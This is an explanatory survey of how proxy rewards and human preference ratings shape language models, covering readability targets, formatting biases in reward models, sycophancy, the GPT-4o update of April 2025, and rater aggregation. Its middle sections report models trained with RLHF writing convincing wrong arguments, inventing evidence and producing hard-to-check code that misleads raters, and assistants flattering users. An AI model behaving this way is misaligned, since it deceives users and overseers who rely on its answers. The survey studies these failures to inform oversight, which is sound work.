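Ribeiro and colleagues first taught Flan-T5-Large, a small language model, to summarise news articles at a requested readability level, then trained it further with this reward. When they requested a score of 90, reinforcement learning raised the average from 67.6 to 77.8. Crowdworkers then compared three summaries of an article at a time. Some picked the most and least readable, and others the most and least informative. The researchers turned these choices into chess-like ratings, with every type of summary starting at 25.

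| Requested level | Average Flesch score | Readability rating | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary summaries) | 50.1 | 18.5 | **30.2** |
| 30 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| 50 | 53.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| 70 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| 90 | 77.8 | **34.7** | 7.9 |

Raising the target from 70 to 90 increased readability by 3.6 points but reduced informativeness by 13.9 points. Rewarding closeness to a target keeps the readability score from rising indefinitely, but it doesn't prevent the loss of content if the developer sets the target too high.

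In the row for level 30, the summaries had a lower Flesch score than the ordinary ones, yet people rated them much more readable. The training must have changed something that the formula doesn't measure. It may have been length, since Ribeiro and colleagues note that reinforcement learning made the model keep less closely to the usual length of a summary.

Simpler summaries also tended to be less faithful to the article. Scores on an automatic check of factual consistency fell from 0.64 at level 50 to 0.58 at level 90. One of the paper's examples, produced with a different method of controlling the level, summarises an article about children's diets. The level 70 summary mentions a separate claim by Virginia Tech researchers that five days of fatty food can change the body's metabolism. The level 90 summary says the children did badly in a game because of a change in how muscles break down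 sugar. The easier version seems to have joined two findings into a cause and an effect.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a reward based only on readability may lead to incoherent text. They tried adding a term for similarity to the original article. The method used in the diet example predicts how readable the rest of a summary will be. With that method, giving most of the weight to similarity raised factual consistency from 0.56 to 0.63 but weakened control over the readability level. With reinforcement learning, it made almost no difference.

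### Plain-language medical summaries

Later studies measured readability and accuracy together on medical text, where mistakes matter more. *FactPICO* (2024) compared summaries of medical research by three models and reports a clear trade-off. Alpaca's summaries were the most factual, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler ones that contained more false additions. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but there is good reason to expect the pattern, because explaining a term in plain words usually means adding information that the source doesn't contain, and that information may be wrong.

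*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared human experts' simplifications of 750 biomedical abstracts, from a public dataset, with simplifications by two models, Mistral and Qwen. The experts' versions had the worst Flesch score, at 39.8, compared with 42.1 for Mistral and 43.6 for Qwen. On Dale–Chall, the experts' versions did best by almost three school grades (9.4, compared with 12.3 and 12.4 for the models). The models shortened the text by about 15%, while the experts lengthened it by 9%. Familiar words and extra explanation improve a Dale–Chall score but may do little for a Flesch score.

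Qwen had the best Flesch score but the lowest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (0.89, compared with 0.91 for both Mistral and the experts). This is weak evidence about accuracy, because a text can lose the word "unless" and still score as very similar to the original.

Models don't write simply by default either. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five models write very short summaries of more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts. All five models' summaries were harder to read than the researchers' own on all seven formulas used. They were also harder than the original abstracts, except that Llama 4's were slightly easier on Dale–Chall. On Flesch–Kincaid, the researchers' summaries averaged grade 15 and the worst model's averaged grade 24. Sentence length accounts for about 70% of that gap, since the model averaged 38 words per sentence and the researchers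 22. A filter that removed the hardest summaries would have done some good here, because a 38-word sentence that could be split in two is needlessly hard to read.

Unlike these studies, *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood the text. Fifty people with no medical training each read three expert-written summaries of health research and three that GPT-5.2 had personalised, then answered comprehension questions and rated the summaries. They understood the personalised summaries better and rated them higher.

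The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the experts. Before reading a personalised summary, people asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, so they had already learned something about it. They also always read the expert-written summaries first and may have improved with practice. In a separate test of five models, Chan and colleagues found that personalising a summary can increase the risk of false statements and of reinforcing a reader's existing beliefs.

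Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, in which readers rated summaries by models and by people similarly but understood the models' summaries less well. A developer who had collected only ratings would have missed the difference in comprehension.

### Experiments on bold text, lists, links and emojis

Formatting is easier to study than readability because a researcher can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. From these answers they made 200 pairs for each format, matching an answer that used the format with a copy that had it removed. A judge that ignores formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time.

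The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo and four open preference models, including reward models and model judges, chose it. Ties count as half a win.

| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | **15.0%** |
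| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | **27.0%** | 55.0% |

The figure for GPT-4 and lists may be slightly too high, because the paper's counts of wins and ties imply 71%. With 200 pairs, a result within about 7 points of 50% could easily be due to chance.

All five models strongly favoured bold text, but they differed on emojis and links. A developer who replaced FsfairX with Skywork-Critic would go from penalising emojis to rewarding them, probably without intending either. ArmoRM scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately before combining them. Zhang and colleagues think this is why it was mostly less biased than the others, though separate scoring didn't reduce its bias towards bold text.

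People did not judge these pairs. The evidence about people comes from 49,865 Arena votes, where 7.6% of the chosen answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text, and 38.8% and 31.7% contained lists. The chosen answers were also 20% longer on average, and Arena's own formatting coefficients shrank when its researchers controlled for length. People's preference for formatting itself is therefore probably much weaker than GPT-4's.

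Zhang and colleagues conclude that people, unlike GPT-4, don't prefer answers with emojis and links. The votes are weak evidence for this, because only about 360 chosen answers and 310 rejected ones contained emojis, too few to rule out a modest preference.

Formatting could outweigh content in GPT-4's preferences. Two models were asked what the last word at the end of the world would be. One listed imaginative possibilities, and the other discussed religion and literature. GPT-4 preferred the second answer. After researchers added bold text and a numbered list to the first answer, GPT-4 preferred that one, even though it was now missing one of its original sentences.

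### How a small bias spreads

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started from about 71,600 preference pairs and removed those that contained the format being tested. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

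The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why so few pairs were enough. A pair in which neither answer has a list provides no direct evidence about lists, so the other 71,000 or so pairs did little to offset the biased ones. Rare formats are therefore the easiest to bias, by accident or on purpose. The same 100 pairs would probably have had less effect in ordinary preference data, where lists appear in both preferred and rejected answers.

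Selection and training then amplify the preference. When Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to choose the best of 256 answers, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also trained versions of a model that rarely used bold text. Some learned from one fixed batch of the model's answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Others generated new answers during training, through either several rounds of DPO or reinforcement learning (PPO).

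| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, several rounds | **26.9%** | **55.6%** | **33.1%** | **80.5%** |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The AlpacaEval win rates come from a GPT-4 judge and are corrected for length. Several rounds of DPO more than tripled the win rate, while the score on school maths rose by less than four points and scores on harder maths and programming barely changed. The model may have improved in ways these tests don't cover. But a judge that picks bold text nine times out of ten would have raised the win rate even if the model had only started using more bold text, and correcting for length doesn't remove that effect.

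### When formatting helps the reader

Formatting helps when it shows structure the content already has. The long answer about the liver test ends with several things to do, and a patient could work through them more easily as a list. A clinician looking for one dose in a long answer has good reason to prefer that the dose be in bold.

The statin advice works poorly as a list. The first bullet might be "keep taking your statin" and the second "jaundice or dark urine", and the patient would have to guess how they are related. The patient needs the word "unless" between them, but lists tend to drop such words because each item stands alone. Explanations of why a treatment works have the same problem, since most of their meaning lies in how one step leads to the next.

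A comprehension test could distinguish useful formatting from decoration, which preferences can't do. Researchers could give people the same answer with key phrases in bold, random phrases in bold, or no bold, then time how long they take to answer questions about it. If raters liked random bold as much as helpful bold but learned less from it, they would be responding to the look of the page.

Links differ from other formatting because they let readers check claims. GPT-4's preference for them would make sense if they led to pages that supported the answer. But Zhang and colleagues don't describe GPT-4 opening the links, so it might have favored invented ones just as much.

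## Whether optimised outputs mislead the people rating them

When a ranking raises approval, the answers it selects may be better, or their mistakes may be harder to notice. A developer can't tell which from ratings alone.

### Three ways approval can rise

If optimised outputs get higher ratings, they may have improved, for example by containing fewer errors. They may instead contain as many errors as before, but raters rightly value the proxy feature itself, such as a clear layout that makes a correct answer easier to follow. Or raters may approve wrong outputs more often than before.

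A rater's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves. If a share *a* of the outputs is correct, and raters approve a share *t* of the correct ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{approval} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose patients rate 100 answers about blood tests, 50 of them correct, and approve 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 55. The table shows three changes that each raise the total to 60.

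| Case | Correct answers | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 50 | 40 | 15 of 50 | 55 | 30% |
| More answers are correct | 60 | 48 | 12 of 40 | **60** | 30% |
| Correct answers are easier to follow | 50 | 45 | 15 of 50 | **60** | 30% |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 50 | 40 | 20 of 50 | **60** | **40%** |

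Accuracy stays flat in the last two rows, but only the last row harms patients. A developer who looks only at approval sees the same improvement in all three rows. Asking the patients which answers were correct wouldn't help, since they would pick the ones they had approved. To tell better answers from more convincing mistakes, the developer needs a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the raters, such as an answer key or a review by a doctor who has the patient's notes and enough time.

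This check takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%, the developer would need about 350 wrong answers from before optimisation and 350 from after it. If half of all answers are wrong, doctors would have to check about 1,400 answers to find that many wrong ones.

### Readers and programmers under time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured false positives, meaning wrong outputs that people judged correct, before and after reinforcement learning in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code for a difficult exercise, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the exercise's tests (34 on average).

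The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

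| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → **70.2%** |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → **65.1%** |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → **47.9%** |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second, the raters made more mistakes than they would have if they had guessed at random. Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

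The raters were still careful. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading tests and for 90% of the programmers, though there were only ten programmers.

The trained reading model's wrong arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which a reader could easily spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3%.

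### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the reading passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

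Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole passage, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from giving both models the full passage.

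They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the exercises. It limited answers to 384 tokens too, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They did not explain this choice in their paper, which presents the training as standard practice.

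The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training with human feedback leaves accuracy unchanged. It provides less evidence about false positives, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether those wrong answers would have misled more people than before training.

The original raters also made real mistakes, whatever caused the model to write as it did. Those mistakes show that people can accept more wrong answers after a model has been trained on a reward that can't detect factual errors. Word count, tone scores and readability formulas can't detect them either. The flawed experiment may therefore be a better guide to training on such proxies than to RLHF at a careful company, though none of these proxies rewards persuasion as directly as a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments.

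### Confident wording

Wording can affect whether raters notice errors even without any training. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 outputs and another to rate the outputs' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although a reader would usually be better off with a refusal than with a false answer.

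The researchers then instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected new ratings. To estimate the true error rate, they carefully checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the answers less accurate.

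Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the ratings, since raters may perceive an answer as more assertive because they already like it. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is stronger evidence, but the researchers knew what they were testing and describe those labels as not strictly unbiased.

Trusting a confident answer would be reasonable if models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a related question, whether models' explanations sound more assertive when the models are internally more certain, and found a correlation of only 0.064. The assertiveness scores are imperfect, since they came from a model whose scores correlated at 0.55 with people's impressions. Still, confident wording appears to carry very little information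 about a model's certainty.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with what the user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model seeks approval in unwanted ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, and used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

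The researchers also tested best-of-n selection. Selecting with the reward model behind Claude 2 produced less truthful answers than selecting with the same reward model after they added a request for truthful answers to its prompt. Stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so this reward model favoured other things besides agreement.

The 2023 analysis didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three sets of human preferences: Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. A model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which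 people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid, factual | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 3.4 | **23.4** | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The Anthropic column fits this well, but in the Arena column voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. That figure may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The comparisons also don't control for length or tone. The model judge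 agreed with people's labels in 92% to 93% of test cases, so labelling errors are probably a smaller problem.

A proxy can reward agreement even if raters don't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a model judge that gave higher scores for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

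An assistant's agreement may also affect what people do afterwards. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. People who received validating advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted and preferred the validating assistants, so ratings collected straight after the conversation would have recorded the validating advice as an improvement.

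### What people say they want and what they reward

Most raters already say they care about accuracy, although caring more might still improve their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first said what they wanted from a chatbot, giving factual, informative answers an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. They then rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

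The researchers compared answers to the same prompt while holding the model, the answer's position on the screen and other measured features constant. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, and the same increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusal language lowered the score by 2.1 points. The survey had no questions about length, lists or refusals.

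Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a proxy for factual content, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality. People may therefore have rewarded length because they cared about facts and took length as a sign of them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu didn't measure whether the longer answers were more accurate. They may have been, since the median answer had only 57 words, and an extra sentence in such a short answer often adds something useful.

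The researchers also tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority rewarded it more. When they measured the attribute with text proxies, such as the density of numbers and names, the average effect was 0.08 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero. When they used other participants' opinions of how well each model did on the attribute, the effect was 0.93 points. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes.

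People's stated priorities were therefore meaningful, but they described impressions of an answer rather than features a program could count. The reasons people gave for their choices also followed how factual or helpful an answer had seemed and were only weakly related to its length, so asking raters won't show a developer whether length swayed them.

These are associations from one dataset, and participants described their impressions after the conversation, when they had picked a favourite. Their opinions of the models were also highly correlated across attributes (0.92 on average), so a general liking for a model may explain part of the link with stated priorities.

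### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that its test users had liked. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory from earlier chats. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

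Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but the company decided the positive results from users outweighed these impressions.

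By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

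This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It gives no figures for the size of the change or the weight of each signal, so it can't show that the thumbs-up signal alone caused the problem. But it is evidence that a model can win user approval and pass automated tests despite a fault that becomes obvious within days of a full release. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the reading experiment reflects normal training, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish this feedback from the judgements of paid annotators, who have less reason to enjoy flattery.

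### When raters are right, and what might help them

Some of what looks like length bias is a reasonable preference. In the PRISM data, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. That pattern would be hard to explain if length only made answers look more accurate. The researchers' automatic search found only about a fifth of these requests, but the evidence suggests that a developer who removed every effect of length would override what some users want.

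Style can also be a real sign of accuracy. In their own checks, Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, although the crowdworkers' error counts didn't reflect this. A developer who picks the simplest draft could therefore end up with more errors, even if the simple wording doesn't mislead anyone.

Where raters are wrong, the obvious remedies are more time, more expertise and better reference material, but researchers have tested these less than one might expect. The answer key for the reading task came from people with no time limit, so people can evidently find the right answers given enough time. But Wen and colleagues didn't test whether raters without a limit could still do so after seeing the trained model's arguments. More time might have helped the programmers less, because a rater whose own tests all pass has little reason to keep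 looking for bugs.

Reference material is of little use to raters who don't have time to read it. The readers in this experiment had the source in front of them, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, and at 240 words a minute they could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. Yazan and colleagues' participants could check answers online, but a warm style still made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues found that access to the passage can greatly improve a reward model's accuracy as a judge, but they changed what the language model could read at the same time, and they didn't test people.

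Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained, well-paid raters or carefully combining several raters' judgements, but they didn't test either. Expertise alone may not be enough, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment changed their preferences when the weaker documents became the longer ones.

Wen and colleagues tested an automatic warning, a detector trained on a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. Changing the reward worked better. Models trained directly on correctness got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This training requires known correct answers, which developers have for programming exercises but rarely for a patient's question about a liver test.

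## How the choice of raters changes the result

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. A patient with a raised liver enzyme may want a plain answer while the patient's doctor wants an exact one, and both may be right about what they need. In the straight-line model of selection, the gain from a proxy depends on its correlation with quality, which is defined by ratings, so the gain depends on who the raters are. Suppose length correlates with patients' ratings at 0.3 and with doctors' ratings at −0.3. Showing the longest of 16 drafts then raises patients' ratings by 0.53 standard deviations on average and lowers doctors' ratings by the same amount. A developer who averaged ratings from equal numbers of patients and doctors would measure no effect.

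### When the vote and the average benefit disagree

Votes also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer long answers and gain 0.1 from getting a long one instead of a short one. The other 40% strongly prefer short answers and gain 1.0 from getting a short one. Long answers win the vote by 60 to 40. But if everyone gets long answers instead of short ones, the average benefit changes by

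$$0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 1.0 = -0.34$$

Short answers are therefore better on average, although most raters vote against them.

Long answers win the vote whenever more than half of the raters prefer them. They have the higher average benefit only when more than about 91% do, because each person who prefers short answers has ten times as much at stake. Between 50% and 91%, the winning answer has the lower average benefit.

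A modest change in the mix of raters can also reverse the vote. If a panel of 100 votes 60 to 40 against short answers and 25 people who want short answers then join, short answers win by 65 to 60, even though the answers and the original raters' preferences haven't changed.

### What pooled comparisons recover

A reward model trained on many people's choices has the same problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer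 students lose information they need to pay for college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a separate score for every answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. If an answer wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score reduces the loss. Training therefore stops only when every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

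Because the Borda count averages over the candidate pool, changing the pool can change the ranking even if the raters stay the same. Suppose the pool from the length example gains a third answer, a copy of the short one with one clumsy sentence. Everyone prefers the short answer to the copy, and the 60% who like long answers prefer the long answer to both.

| Answer | Preferred to the long answer | Preferred to the short answer | Preferred to the clumsy copy | Average |
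|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Clumsy copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer now ranks first, although 60% of raters still prefer the long one. This matters in practice because language models often write many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording or length, as Halpern and colleagues point out. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

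The result also depends on how the developer records votes. Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. The long answer wins a majority against each of the other two, so it returns to first place.

These proofs describe an ideal reward model. A real one uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

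### When votes carry information about strength

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by average benefit if raters' departures from the average opinion are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution. The length example doesn't meet this condition because the same people consistently dislike long answers and care far more about length than everyone else does.

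The example also assumed that raters always vote for the answer they prefer, but those who barely care may vote almost at random. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 0.1 from long answers choose them 52% of the time, and those who gain 1.0 from short answers choose long ones 27% of the time. Long answers then get 42% of all votes and lose. Inconsistent voting helps here because the raters who care most vote most consistently.

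This only works up to a point, because a person can't choose short answers more than 100% of the time. If the short-answer group gained 5 instead of 1, long answers would get 31.8% of the votes. If it gained 10, they would still get 31.5%, even though the average benefit of short answers would roughly double, from 1.94 to 3.94. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context stays hidden, no method can always recover the order of average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

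If each rater judges only one pair, an even vote could mean that nobody cares or that two equal groups have strong but opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time a rater takes may also indicate how strong the preference is.

Aiming for average benefit is still a value judgement. It assumes that one person's gain can be measured on the same scale as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

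### An experiment with two sets of instructions

The mix of raters can have large effects on a real reward model. In Anthropic's dataset of conversations, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in some pairs and the less harmful answer in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They then had all three models score a safe answer and a harmful answer to each jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

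The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness ratings in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The two parts of the dataset also contain different prompts, so the raters' instructions may not explain the whole difference, but the scores from the model trained on both did not closely match either group's ratings.

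Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range when raters disagree about it. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that a dataset mixes raters who want different things, even without a record of who the raters were.

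### Clinicians and the public

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up a version of Chatbot Arena for clinicians that checks the licences of users in the United States. Clinicians ask their own medical questions and vote much as visitors to the public site do. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models.

Clinicians also tended to choose longer answers: the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But when the researchers included length, formatting and citations in a Bradley–Terry model, much as style control does, length was no longer statistically significant. The table compares the coefficients with those from the public Arena in August 2024.

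| Feature | Public Arena | MedArena | MedArena 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | **0.249** | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Bold | 0.019 | **0.631** | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | 0.031 | **−0.399** | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Clinicians may care about length as much as the public does. The MedArena interval for length includes the public value of 0.249, and 1,571 votes are too few to tell whether the two groups differ.

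The results for bold and lists are significant but hard to interpret, so they are weak evidence that clinicians dislike lists. Chatbots often start each bullet point with a bold phrase, so the two features tend to appear together, and a statistical model can then give one a large positive coefficient and the other a negative one. Between equally strong models, an answer one unit higher in bold alone would win about 65% of votes, compared with about 56% for an answer one unit higher in both. The list count also includes only bullets made with hyphens or asterisks, not numbered lists.

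The two sites differ in their questions and models as well as their users. MedArena's questions are medical, with about a third asking for medical knowledge and another third about treatments and guidelines. It offers only commercial models, while the public site has also tested unreleased ones. Either difference could change the coefficients even if clinicians had the same tastes as everyone else.

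Controlling for style changed MedArena's ratings only slightly, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, and style control also raised its rating on the public site.

Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their choices. About a third of these reasons mentioned depth or detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. On questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. On questions about documentation, 75% concerned depth and detail.

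Wu and colleagues report that clinicians took a median of 55 seconds and an average of 2.5 minutes to judge a pair. They contrast this with the few seconds they say is typical on the public site. But two answers of this length contain roughly 1,300 words, so many clinicians, like the lawyers, must have skimmed them. The researchers also caution that MedArena measures preference, not clinical correctness.

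### Experts and non-experts judging the same answers

A fairer way to test the effect of expertise is to have experts and non-experts judge the same answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers. Another language model identified which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers measured how well each rater's choices matched the trait, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

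| The chosen answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | **0.38** |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | **0.29** |
| Uses more formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | **0.17** |

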